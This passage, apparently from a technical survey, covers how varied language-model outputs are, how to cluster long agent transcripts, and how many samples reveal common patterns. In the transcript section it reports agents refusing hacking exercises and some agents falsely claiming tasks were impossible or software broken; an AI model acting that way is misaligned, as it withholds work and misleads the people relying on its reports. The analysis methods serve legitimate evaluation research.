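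The paper's best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Its two-dimensional map of 1,250 responses shows "just two primary clusters", a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

As Parikh notes, a reanalysis published in September 2026 disputes the strength of this evidence. The critics collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and obtained 2,150 of the original responses from Jiang and colleagues.

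| | Jiang and colleagues | The reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphors about time | Two clusters, river and weaver | One dominant image (river) and a long tail |
| Baseline for similarity | Responses to unrelated prompts, at 0.1 to 0.2 | Different ideas in response to the same prompt, at about 0.7 |
| Pairs above 0.8 | 61% of pairs from the same model and prompt, with a sampling method meant to add variety | 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas |
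| Remedy | Changes to training | Not established; rewording the prompt helps somewhat |

The critics are convincing about the clusters. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions or more, and the two directions on a map like this captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in their data. Responses that look close together on the map may be far apart in the other dimensions. When the critics had a language model label the images in each text, "river" appeared in 80.5% of the 750 new responses and 90.2% of the 2,150 original ones. "Thief" appeared in 4.5% of the original responses and "weaving" in only 3.3%.

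The models look no more original after this correction, because one image appearing in 90% of outputs is a more extreme case of dominance than two clusters. Part of the long tail comes from one model that answered with lists of ideas. Leaving out its 50 responses reduces the number of different images in the original responses from 144 to 78. Because a response can contain several images, river appears in 90% of responses but makes up 54% of the images when each is counted separately.

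The dispute about similarity is over which baseline to use. Responses to unrelated prompts differ in topic, vocabulary and often format, so almost any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than responses to unrelated prompts. The critics instead measured the similarity between answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they identified different ideas. A similarity of 0.8 is far above 0.1 but only slightly above these medians.

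An effect remains under this stricter baseline, because the 61% of pairs above 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues found is still two to three times the rate among pairs with different ideas. The critics' baseline may even be too strict, because it comes from model responses. If models share a style when they write about a given topic, that style raises the baseline and hides part of the convergence. Jiang and colleagues have shown that responses to the same prompt are unusually similar. Their baseline can't separate out the similarity that comes from repeated ideas, which the critics have shown is less than the original comparison suggests. The critics haven't shown that models are diverse.

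Another of the original measurements has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar responses to each request and found that they came from about eight different models on average. The number would be one if every model had its own distinct answers, and the critics calculated that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is well below 22, so the models overlap but still differ. Nobody has measured this number for 25 human writers.

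A human baseline would settle more of the argument than further analysis of model outputs. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might also favour the image. The critics discarded a small pilot with paid online participants because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The human answers in the census don't have this problem because they predate chatbots, but they cover only single words.

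The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues found that min-p, a sampling method intended to increase variety, left most responses similar, and concluded that developers need to change how they train models. The critics object that the failure of one sampling method doesn't rule out other fixes. They tried five rewordings of the prompt, such as asking the model to avoid clichés, on 12 topics. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified. But the share that couldn't be classified roughly doubled, and the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, so there is no good evidence yet that rewording adds new ideas.

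### Choosing a baseline

To call a pattern unusual, an analyst has to compare its share of the outputs with a baseline distribution. The right baseline depends on the question, and the same pattern can be unusual against one baseline but not another.

| Baseline | What it can establish | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | Whether models are narrower than people | "Oak" has 95% of model answers and 31% of people's | Differences in the task or the group of people |
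| Another model | Whether a habit belongs to one model | "Plea" is common only in Gemma 3's poems | Habits that all models share, such as "light" |
| An earlier checkpoint or release | Whether a change to the model changed the pattern | One model's share of "serendipity" rose from 0% to 14% in one stage of training | Habits that were there all along |
| What the prompt alone would produce | How much repetition comes from answering the same question | Different ideas about one topic have a similarity of about 0.7 | Style that the model adds to every answer |

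The right comparison depends on what the team is trying to decide. Suppose a team finds that its model opens 17% of its poems with the same phrase. If the team wants to know whether last week's update caused this, it should compare the model with the previous version. If it is thinking of switching suppliers, it should compare with another supplier's model. If it wants to know whether readers will find the poems strange, it should compare them with human poems. If it suspects its own instructions are the cause, it should run the same model with several other prompts.

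Human answers seem the natural baseline for open-ended writing when the goal is to match people. If the user has a different goal, the baseline is the distribution they want, and the analyst has to write it down before looking for departures from it. For example, someone generating practice data for a language course may want rare fruits to appear far more often than people name them.

The effect of the prompt alone is the hardest baseline to estimate, because every response is also shaped by its writer. One substitute is to compare pairs of responses with different ideas, but this works only as well as the labels that separate the ideas. Another is to draw words in proportion to their frequency, as in the census. This rules out word frequency alone as an explanation of the top answers, but doesn't show what a varied set of answers would look like.

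A comparison with any baseline needs the same prompt, matching rule and number of samples on both sides. Small differences in wording can create a false result. When Parikh's prompt asked for a gemstone, 30% of the answers were diamond, but this rose to 88% in a group of 44 models when the prompt asked for "a precious stone", the wording in the human study. Comparing the 30% with the human figure would have confused the effect of the wording with a difference between models and people, so Parikh reran the six categories whose wording differed.

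Comparisons over time also need an estimate of how much results vary by chance. Parikh repeated 31 of the prompts with 41 models about three months after the first round. The distance between the two rounds' answer distributions averaged 0.031 bits per category, compared with 0.028 between random halves of the same answers. The top answer changed in two categories, gemstones and insects, but the average distance was too close to the chance level to be evidence that the models had changed.

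### Where in training the outputs narrow

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then teach it to behave like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. Preference training then teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning comes last. A few developers publish a copy of the model after each stage, so researchers can see at which stage outputs become less varied.

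Parikh ran the census prompts on such copies, 20 times each. OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, changed most at supervised fine-tuning. The first two columns of figures compare its answers with those of the 105 models in the census, and the last comes from a separate test with about 200 attempts per stage.

| Stage | Answers matching the most common one | Average surprise | "Serendipity" for "Pick a word" |
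|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 5.88 bits | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 2.44 bits | 14% |
| Preference training | 58% | 2.18 bits | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 2.15 bits | 2% |

Two smaller models also changed most at supervised fine-tuning, although one, Tülu 3 8B, then moved slightly away from the common answers. Part of the change at fine-tuning occurs because a base model hasn't learned to answer questions and may produce irrelevant text. Parikh therefore looked at the probabilities the models assigned to about six likely answers per category. The base models already ranked the census's top answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning didn't raise that proportion, so in most categories it seems to have made an answer that the base model already ranked first more likely to appear.

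Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They gave the Artificial Hivemind requests to four open models and found that responses were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning and became only modestly more similar in later stages. Most requests had an average similarity above 0.7. Responses with different ideas can also score high, so that number alone doesn't prove that the ideas had converged. The comparison between stages is more informative because it applies the same measure to the same requests at each stage.

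Their second experiment counts ideas directly. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the test topics. They then asked it for 100 metaphors on each of five topics, and one image clearly dominated for four of them. The model learned the form of a metaphor from the fine-tuning examples, but the dominant images must have come from elsewhere, most likely pretraining.

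Fortier and colleagues next added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image's share of the outputs rose to between 48% and 92%. When it used the sixth most common image, the share stayed between 1% and 12%. The model didn't learn implausible images, such as time as a sandwich. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a pattern but not introduce one. Their follow-up test weakens the claim that it can't introduce one, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for the model to learn it.

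"Serendipity" may be a pattern that fine-tuning introduced. The OLMo base model never produced it in 199 attempts, but it became the top answer immediately after supervised fine-tuning. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of those contain a simulated tool for picking random words, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh treats this as a correlation. Training the same base model with and without those examples would test whether they cause the pattern.

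Base models aren't reliably diverse either. Fortier and colleagues report that suitable prompts, without further training, can make a base model converge on preferred outputs much as an assistant does. Analysts who switch to a base model for more variety should therefore check its outputs under the exact prompt they plan to use.

Training after the base model still affects how narrow a model becomes. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 models descend from the same base, but v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 census categories, while v3.2 did so in 7. Their most common answers differed in 40 categories. At temperature 0, the gap between their surprise scores shrank from 1.6 bits to about 0.55, which suggests the newer training mainly made the model sample more widely and changed its first choices less.

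## How are recurring behaviours found in long agent transcripts?

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its transcript records its messages, its tool calls and the tools' results. Two full transcripts almost never match, even when the agent behaved the same way in both. Analysts therefore reduce each transcript to a short summary, the answer to a question about it, or single steps, which they can compare across transcripts.

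Transcripts differ mainly because they are long. If an agent takes its most likely action 90% of the time at every step, its most common sequence of 50 actions appears in only 0.5% of runs, and its most common sequence of 200 actions in about one run in 1.4 billion. Many tasks take more than 200 steps. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) introduces 200 long tasks in real software, such as medical imaging and astronomy programs, and runs on them averaged 425 steps.

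### Choosing what to compare

Summaries are useful for finding behaviours that nobody has thought to look for. Specific questions, such as whether the agent refused part of the task, give answers that are easier to count but miss other behaviours. Examining single steps reveals small habits that a summary would probably leave out, such as looking up the same fact in every run, but can't show a behaviour that unfolds over a whole run. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, describes an analysis of refusals that used entire transcripts because an agent can refuse at first and then do the task.

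The meaning of a share also depends on the unit being counted, as it does when an analyst counts phrases by output or by occurrence. Aggarwal and colleagues found that in failed runs, agents spent 78% of their steps retrying actions that had not taken effect, and that agents checked their own work in 91% of successful runs. The first figure is a share of steps and the second is a share of runs, so they don't belong in the same ranking.

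### From transcripts to clusters

Many current methods resemble Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, note that similar tools already existed for other kinds of text. They mostly grouped conversations by what the user wanted, but the same procedure can group transcripts by what the model did, because the question in the first step determines which transcripts end up together. The procedure has six steps:

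1. **Describe.** A language model reads each transcript and answers an open question about it in one or two sentences. It has no list of answers to choose from, so it can describe behaviour that nobody expected.
2. **Embed.** A second model turns each description into an embedding, which in Clio is a list of 768 numbers.
3. **Cluster.** A program groups nearby embeddings. Clio uses k-means, for which the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The program places k centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
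4. **Name.** A language model reads a sample of 50 descriptions from the cluster and the 50 closest ones outside it, then writes a name that separates the two.
5. **Merge.** The model proposes broader categories that cover several clusters and removes duplicates.
6. **Reassign.** The model compares the contents with the final list of categories and puts each item where it fits best.

The last step, reassignment, is necessary because the model names each cluster after reading only some of its members, and the name may not fit the others. Clio reassigns whole clusters, so a conversation that was put in the wrong cluster moves with the rest. Reassigning each transcript separately corrects such errors but takes many more model calls.

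Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each would cost $48.81, including $45 for the descriptions. At the same prices, describing 100,000 agent transcripts of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,500. That is 2.5 cents per transcript, which is little if each run cost several dollars, but the analyst would have to pay it again for each new question.

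Clio also removes any cluster with too few conversations or user accounts, to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. With that minimum, Clio would lose a pattern that appears in 120 conversations if it split them into three clusters of 40. Anthropic doesn't apply the minimums when it uses Clio to investigate misuse. It always keeps k secret, because people who knew it could work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

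### Testing Clio on known topics

To check Clio's results, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%, partly because some of those topics overlap.

This test is easier than the real task because the researchers gave Clio the 20 correct topics at the merging stage. The 94% therefore measures how well Clio describes and sorts conversations, not whether it can come up with the right topics. When Clio generated its own list, most of the categories were sensible, but some known topics no longer had a clear category. For instance, many questions about geopolitics ended up in a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

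Human reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of real conversations to clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of a cluster's conversations didn't clearly belong there. This is reassuring about the clusters' contents but provides little evidence about their sizes, because the program could split one behaviour into ten clusters and every conversation could still belong in its cluster.

### Later designs

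To analyse retries and self-checks, Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model summarise each of about 3,000 runs by Gemini 3 Flash, then combined the summaries into 15 recurring patterns. They compared how common each pattern was in failed and successful runs. Exploring menus and looking for the right controls was very common in both groups, at 76% in one and 67% in the other, so it does little to distinguish failure from success. Someone who read only the failed runs would have ranked it among the main problems. Retrying is more likely to be a problem, since it took up 78% of the steps in failed runs and 39% in successful ones.

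Self-checks appeared in 91% of successful runs and 70% of failed ones. Assuming the overall success rate was 22.6%, as on the main test set, runs with a self-check succeeded about 28% of the time and runs without one about 8%. The checks may not have caused the difference, because an agent stuck on a hard task may never get as far as checking its work. Aggarwal and colleagues tested a related change on their 200 longest tasks. A second model reviewed each finished run and gave the agent feedback on what was missing. The success rate rose from 11.5% to 14.0%, but that is only five more tasks, too few to establish whether checking improves success.

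Several other systems look only for failures. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes two, AdaMAST and ErrorMap, which use language models to build a taxonomy of what went wrong, meaning an organised list of categories. AdaMAST builds its taxonomy from an agent system's own transcripts. Such a list helps people decide what to read first, but without successful runs to compare with, it can't show whether a behaviour is more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, has a language model look for problems in transcripts and, by Dar's account, uses clustering only afterwards to organise what the model found.

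Taxi groups single steps instead of whole runs. Dar works at Rival, the company that built it, so the paper is the company's own report on its system. A January 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Global CoT Analysis*, also worked with steps, though Dar notes that it compared a model's reasoning on only one prompt at a time. Taxi can assign a step to a category in three ways:

| Method | A step belongs to a category if | Steps it assigns |
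|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | its embedding is closest to that category's centre | all |
| Text patterns | its text matches a search pattern | only those that match |
| Decision model | a model picks that category's written definition | all, except those where the model picks "none of these" or is too unsure |

A decision model returns a choice with probabilities rather than text, so it is cheaper than an ordinary language model. Dar calls this part of Taxi experimental because nobody has yet tested it across the whole system.

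The report describes five problems that Taxi's users found through clusters. In one, a search tool wrongly returned "no matches" for valid search patterns. The agents tried something else and often finished the task, so no single run looked broken, but the failed searches formed a cluster. In another, agents looked up the same unchanging fact thousands of times. Grouping steps can therefore expose problems that don't show up in success rates, but the examples can't establish how often, because the company chose them and didn't report how many clusters were useless.

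Dar also applied Taxi to a public benchmark in which four models judged whether 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws were genuine. This produced 10,515 runs with 87,140 steps. Text patterns sorted the steps by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. Embeddings sorted most of the same steps by what the code was about, such as database queries or web forms. Someone using embeddings to find repeated behaviour could therefore get a list of repeated subjects instead. This is less of a problem in Clio's procedure because the question in the first step can direct the description towards behaviour.

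### What text search finds and misses

Text search works best when a program wrote the text. Dubois and colleagues recommend it for standard error messages such as "command not found" and "permission denied", which have the same wording in every run. It can also find patterns unrelated to behaviour. In the security benchmark, all four models were wrong about 574 warnings, when about 120 would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Dar searched the file paths the agents had opened and found that 265 of the 574 came from a single code repository. Much of the code there looked exploitable, although the benchmark labelled only 5% of its warnings as genuine. Almost half of the shared errors may therefore come from questionable labels rather than from the models.

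Keyword search is much less reliable for text that a model wrote. Dubois and colleagues investigated why agents did worse than expected on a set of hacking exercises. After reading some transcripts, they suspected that the agents were refusing, so they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed clear ones that were phrased differently, and the phrasing varied between generations of models. They don't report what fraction of refusals the search missed.

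They then gave a language model written definitions of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. On 400 transcripts labelled by one researcher, the model had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the same category as the researcher 99.0% of the time. Because these results rely on one person's labels for a fairly clear-cut behaviour, they are weak evidence of how well the model would classify subtler ones.

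A search can also match text that means the opposite of what was sought. Dar wanted to find cases where an agent had concluded that a program handled its input safely, but the same words appear when an agent explains that a protection is inadequate. A decision model can take the rest of the sentence into account. Dar used one to divide 1,546 verdicts of "vulnerable" by whether the agent had shown how an attacker could reach the flaw. The verdicts were right 18% of the time when the agent had shown a route and 9% when it had not. About 11% of all the warnings were genuine, so a verdict without a route was no more accurate than calling every warning genuine.

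### One behaviour in several clusters

Clustering can split one behaviour across several groups, just as a strict matching rule counts each wording of a pattern separately. Tamkin and colleagues warn that several Clio clusters may describe the same behaviour, and this happened in their test data. When Clio generated its own categories, it divided 763 conversations in which users asked for help with academic cheating among several categories. The largest was about cheating, and the next was about unethical research and falsified results.

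In the earlier example, a developer has 1,100 failed runs, half of which have the same cause. If k-means divides them into 50 clusters of equal size, each has 22 runs, or 2% of the total. The common cause fills about 25 of these clusters, so a chart of cluster sizes shows no dominant problem. The merging step can fix this only if the cluster names make the shared cause visible. If the names describe the tasks instead ("failed to update a spreadsheet", "failed to export an image"), the model has no basis for merging the clusters.

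Taxi lists pairs of clusters that may need merging because their centres are close, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 by default. The analyst or their agent then reads samples from both clusters before merging them. The samples should include members far from the centre, because a mixed cluster can look uniform near its centre.

### Details that summaries leave out

Clio's descriptions were accurate for 93 of 100 random conversations and 98 of 100 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The main problem was that descriptions of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests, usually keeping the more harmful ones. This would make harmful requests look relatively more common than they are. The problem is probably worse for agent transcripts, which can contain hundreds of steps.

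Clio's instructions for the description exclude all proper nouns to protect privacy, so an overused character name, such as Elara in invented biographies, could never become a Clio cluster. An analyst working with synthetic data doesn't have this privacy concern and can ask the model to include names.

Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting long transcripts into parts, because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. They also warn that a model may report something that isn't in the transcript. Asking the model to cite the lines it relied on reduces these false reports and makes the remaining reports easier to check.

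### Behaviours missing from the list

Even a list of behaviours written after reading transcripts can miss some. While checking their refusal labels, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some models gave up and claimed that the exercise was impossible or the software was broken, so they had to rewrite one of their definitions to include this. The guide recommends adding an "other" category with a written explanation to record unfamiliar behaviour.

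The way a system assigns steps determines how it handles a new behaviour. If it assigns each step to the nearest cluster centre, every new step joins an existing cluster, however poorly it fits, so a new behaviour looks like growth in an old one. With text patterns or a decision model, a new step can remain unassigned, so a rising share of unassigned steps is a warning that the list of behaviours is out of date. Dar acknowledges that an old taxonomy can distort the picture of new data.

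A list built automatically from the data can have gaps too. Dar used a decision model to score 11,760 steps from the security benchmark as possible mistakes, then built 28 categories from the 594 highest-scoring steps. One group of categories, covering agents that drew a conclusion from a failed or empty search, had a rate of 3.1 to 5.6 per 1,000 steps for three of the models and 0.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

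Another analysis in the same report found that 4% to 14% of verdicts came straight after a failed search or file read, and that Claude was one of three models that called the code vulnerable less often after such failures. Runs averaged about eight steps, so even 4% of verdicts would be about 5 per 1,000 steps. Some of those verdicts may have been reasonable, and Dar describes the rates as lower bounds because the categories cover only the highest-scoring 5% of steps. But a reader who saw only the table of mistakes could easily conclude that Claude never does this.

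### Why cluster sizes depend on settings

Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations vary continuously rather than falling into clearly separate groups. K-means still divides them into exactly k clusters, so the boundaries depend partly on k. Their cost estimate assumes a hierarchy with 1,000 small clusters, 100 medium ones and 10 large ones. The average cluster therefore holds 0.1% of conversations at the lowest level, 1% in the middle and 10% at the top. Whether a typical cluster is a heavy hitter at φ = 1% depends on the level.

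When Taxi builds categories with a decision model, it sets an upper limit on each category's share. It prioritises splitting categories above this limit and blocks mergers that would exceed it. This makes the list easier to browse, but harder to use for finding out whether a single behaviour dominates.

The choice of transcripts also affects how common a behaviour appears. Clio sometimes samples individual responses and then keeps one per conversation, which makes long conversations more likely to be included than if it sampled conversations directly. In agent data, the mix of tasks has a large effect, so a behaviour can become more common simply because the tasks changed. Dar compared how often different behaviours occurred in pairs of runs, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Runs by two different models on the same security warning scored 0.58 on average, while runs by one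 model on two different warnings scored 0.29.

Tamkin and colleagues treat clusters as leads that need further investigation, and cluster sizes call for the same caution. An analyst can repeat the clustering with half and twice as many clusters to see which behaviours still form some of the largest ones. For those behaviours, it is better to count the transcripts that match a written definition than to report the size of a cluster. The definition should be applied to every transcript.

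## How many samples are needed to find every common pattern?

About 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing a particular pattern that makes up 1% of outputs, and about 760 give a 95% chance of seeing every pattern at least that common. Measuring how common each pattern is takes many more samples. These numbers assume that the samples are independent and come from one fixed distribution, that the labels are right, and that the analyst chose the number of samples in advance. Correlated samples and rules for stopping early need different calculations.

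### The chance of missing a pattern

If a pattern appears in a share p of outputs, the chance that a single sample misses it is 1 − p. For independent samples these probabilities multiply, so the chance that n samples all miss it is (1 − p)^n. An analyst who reads 100 outputs therefore has a 37% chance of missing a given 1% pattern. Reading 300 lowers that chance to 4.9%.

The same formula gives an upper limit on how common an unseen pattern can be. Setting (1 − p)^n to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, calls the rule of three. If an analyst looks for a behaviour in 1,000 samples and never finds it, its share could still be as high as about 0.3%.

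Proving high reliability therefore takes many samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) lists nine combinations of model and question template with no failures in 100,000 evaluations, where each result was a majority vote of eight answers. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. By the rule of three, 100,000 independent successes only rule out failure rates above about three in 100,000. Proving five nines with 95% confidence would take about 300,000.

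*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) drew at least 16,384 samples per problem because, with n samples, success rates below 1/n will probably look like zero. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failure rates near zero with few samples and higher, steadier rates with more. Estimates from small samples are correct on average, but someone who runs only one small test will probably underestimate the risk of a rare failure. If a failure occurs in 2% of outputs, 82% of ten-sample tests will find no failures, and the other 18% will find a rate of at least 10%.

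### Finding all the common patterns

An analyst looking for every heavy hitter has more chances to miss one. If each output carries one item, there are at most 1/φ heavy hitters, and n samples miss each of them with probability at most (1 − φ)^n, which is no more than e^(−φn). By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance of missing any heavy hitter is therefore at most e^(−φn)/φ. To keep this below δ, the analyst needs

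n ≥ ln(1/(φδ)) / φ.

For φ = 1% and δ = 5%, this is ln(2,000)/0.01, or about 760.

| Threshold φ | Samples to see one given pattern of share φ | Samples to see every pattern of share φ or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 53 |
| 5% | 59 | 120 |
| 1% | 299 | 761 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,904 |

*Both columns allow a 5% chance of a miss.*

The bound is close to exact in the worst case, where 100 patterns each have a share of 1%. Most distributions need fewer samples. In the running example, where A has a share of 30%, B has 8% and C has 2%, only C is at much risk of being missed, and 149 samples are enough to see all three with 95% probability. But the analyst doesn't know these shares before sampling.

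When each output can contain up to d items, the formula becomes ln(d/(φδ))/φ. A 500-word story has 496 five-word runs, so d is 496, and finding every run that appears in at least 1% of stories takes about 1,380 stories, less than twice as many as for single labels. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* that if d has no limit, no useful guarantee can depend on n alone. They instead estimate the average number of items per output from the data.

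The analyst can also fix the sample size and calculate how common an unseen pattern could be. With one item per output and n = 1,000, Painsky's bound implies, with 95% confidence, that every unseen pattern has a share below about 0.78%. The union bound gives almost the same number. Neither bound depends on k, the number of patterns the model can produce. A simpler correction to the rule of three, ln(k/δ)/n, grows with k and only limits the largest unseen share to 1.7% when k is one million.

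A sample can contain every heavy hitter without showing the analyst which patterns they are. For K equally likely types, *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the expected number seen in n draws as K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^n). If the tail in the running example holds 5,000 equally likely patterns with a combined share of 60%, the same reasoning implies that a sample of 760 outputs would contain A, B and C, plus about 440 different tail patterns, most of which would appear only once. To separate the common patterns from the rest, the analyst has to estimate each pattern's share.

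### Measuring a share

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate one pattern's share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share in n samples is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²), whatever the true share. Setting this bound to 5% with ε = 0.01 gives an n of about 18,400.

The usual approximation treats the count as binomial and its error as normal, which gives n ≈ 1.96² p(1 − p)/ε². For p = 5%, that is about 1,800 samples, a tenth of the number given by Hoeffding's inequality.

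Most of the gap comes from the variance. A yes-or-no label has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at p = 5% but 0.25 at p = 50%. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the 50% case, which accounts for a factor of about 5.3. The remaining factor of 1.9 arises because Hoeffding's inequality holds at every sample size, while the normal approximation can be wrong when counts are small.

Bernstein's inequality gives a number in between, about 3,750 samples at p = 5%. It also holds at every sample size, but it takes the variance into account, as Kontorovich and Painsky (2024) explain in *Distribution Estimation under the Infinity Norm*. To plan with either this inequality or the binomial formula, an analyst needs a rough estimate of p, perhaps from a pilot. Without an estimate, the binomial formula's worst case is about 9,600 samples.

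A margin of error of one percentage point is also too wide for rare patterns, since an estimate of 1% could then mean a true share anywhere from about 0% to 2%. Measuring a 1% share to within a tenth of its value takes about 38,000 samples, compared with 299 to see the pattern once.

### Why the leader looks more common than it is

The sample share of a pattern chosen in advance is correct on average, but the share of the most common pattern in the sample tends to be too high, because a pattern is more likely to rank first when chance has raised its share. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the bias is worst when many competitors are close.

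*Valuing Winners* (2026) calculates the bias in the larger of two independent estimates with the same true value. Pattern shares aren't quite independent, since an output that carries one pattern can't carry the other. Adjusting for this gives a bias of about √(p/(πn)) for two patterns with share p each in n samples. If each share is 8%, the more frequent pattern's sample share averages 9.6% with 100 samples and 8.5% with 1,000. The bias grows with the number of equally common patterns. With 100 patterns of 1% each and 100 samples, the most frequent one appears about four times on average, a sample share of 4%.

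The bias almost disappears when one pattern is much more common than the others. In the running example, A nearly always appears more often than B even with 100 samples, so choosing the most frequent pattern is effectively the same as choosing A in advance.

### Intervals for every pattern at once

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time. If an analyst calculates separate intervals for 20 patterns, one of them may well miss its true value. Simultaneous intervals are wider, so that there is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain their true values. They also remain valid if the analyst reports only the most common patterns after seeing the results.

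Confidence intervals computed separately for each answer can fail completely for the most common answer in the sample. Kontorovich and Painsky describe a survey of 100 people with thousands of equally popular answers. The top answer must get at least one vote, so the lower end of its exact 95% interval is at least 0.025%. But if there are 5,000 answers, each has a true share of 0.02%, so the interval for the top answer always misses the true value.

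A Bonferroni correction makes the intervals simultaneous by dividing the 5% chance of error equally among all possible patterns, of which the running example has 5,003. The table shows exact binomial intervals, assuming each pattern appears as often as expected.

| Pattern and true share | Samples | Count | Separate 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 30% | 100 | 30 | 21% to 40% | 13% to 52% |
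| B, 8% | 100 | 8 | 3.5% to 15% | 0.9% to 26% |
| C, 2% | 100 | 2 | 0.2% to 7% | 0% to 16% |
| A, 30% | 1,000 | 300 | 27% to 33% | 24% to 37% |
| B, 8% | 1,000 | 80 | 6.4% to 9.9% | 4.7% to 12.4% |
| C, 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 1.2% to 3.1% | 0.6% to 4.7% |

With 100 samples, A is clearly a heavy hitter at φ = 1%, B just misses the threshold under the simultaneous interval, and the result for C is very uncertain. C has a 13% chance of not appearing at all and a 27% chance of appearing only once, which would make it look just like dozens of tail patterns.

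With 1,000 samples, C is almost certain to appear, but whether the analyst can conclude that its rate is above the 1% threshold depends on whether they chose C before seeing the results. If they did, they can use the separate interval, which lies entirely above 1%. Otherwise they need the simultaneous interval, which extends down to 0.6%. Raising its lower end above 1% would take about 2,600 samples, assuming C appears in them at its true rate.

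The Bonferroni correction requires a limit on the number of possible patterns, which analysts often don't have. *Safe Learning-Based Control of Stochastic Jump Linear Systems* (2019) derives simultaneous intervals from a bound on the error in cumulative shares, the running totals of the patterns' shares in a fixed order. Each pattern's share is the difference between two neighbouring totals, so its error is at most twice the largest error in the totals. The intervals hold for any number of patterns, but they are ±8.6 points at n = 1,000, and narrowing them to ±1 point takes about 74,000 samples.

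Kontorovich and Painsky get narrower intervals by using the sample shares. In a typical sample of 10,000 American surnames, their margin was ±1.08 percentage points, compared with ±3.45 for an older bound. The intervals for Smith (2.13%) and Johnson (1.65%) still overlapped.

For samples with one item each, *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) shows that an analyst can test which pattern is more common by comparing the leader directly with the runner-up, even if their intervals overlap. If the two were equally common, each output showing one of them would be like a fair coin toss, so the analyst applies an ordinary two-tailed test to the two counts. In the paper's example, a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, Donald Trump led Ted Cruz by 276 to 214, which gives a p-value of 0.006.

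This test needs no correction even though the analyst picked the two candidates after seeing the results. The two-tailed test already allows for either of them leading, and Hung and Fithian prove that having more candidates requires no further correction. With 213 Smiths and 165 Johnsons, the p-value is about 0.016, so Smith is the most common surname at the 5% level even though the intervals overlap.

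The same procedure can check the rest of the ranking, one neighbouring pair at a time, until a test fails. With 100 samples and the expected counts, it confirms that A leads B (30 to 8, p ≈ 0.0005) but not that B leads C (8 to 2, p ≈ 0.11). With 1,000 samples it confirms the order of all three.

### Estimating what the samples haven't shown

The missing mass is the total probability of all patterns that haven't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate of it is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of patterns that appeared exactly once and n is the number of samples. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

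*Forking* (2026) includes a short derivation. In n + 1 samples, a pattern of share p appears exactly once with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)^n. Dividing by n + 1 leaves p(1 − p)^n, the probability that the first n samples miss the pattern and the next one contains it. Summing over all patterns gives the expected missing mass after n samples. The estimate f₁/n uses n samples instead of n + 1, so it is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

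In 1,000 samples from the running example, about 532 patterns appear exactly once, all from the tail. The estimated missing mass is 532/1,000, or 53%, and the true value is also 53% on average. So more than half of further outputs would show a pattern not in the first 1,000 samples, even though the analyst has already found every heavy hitter.

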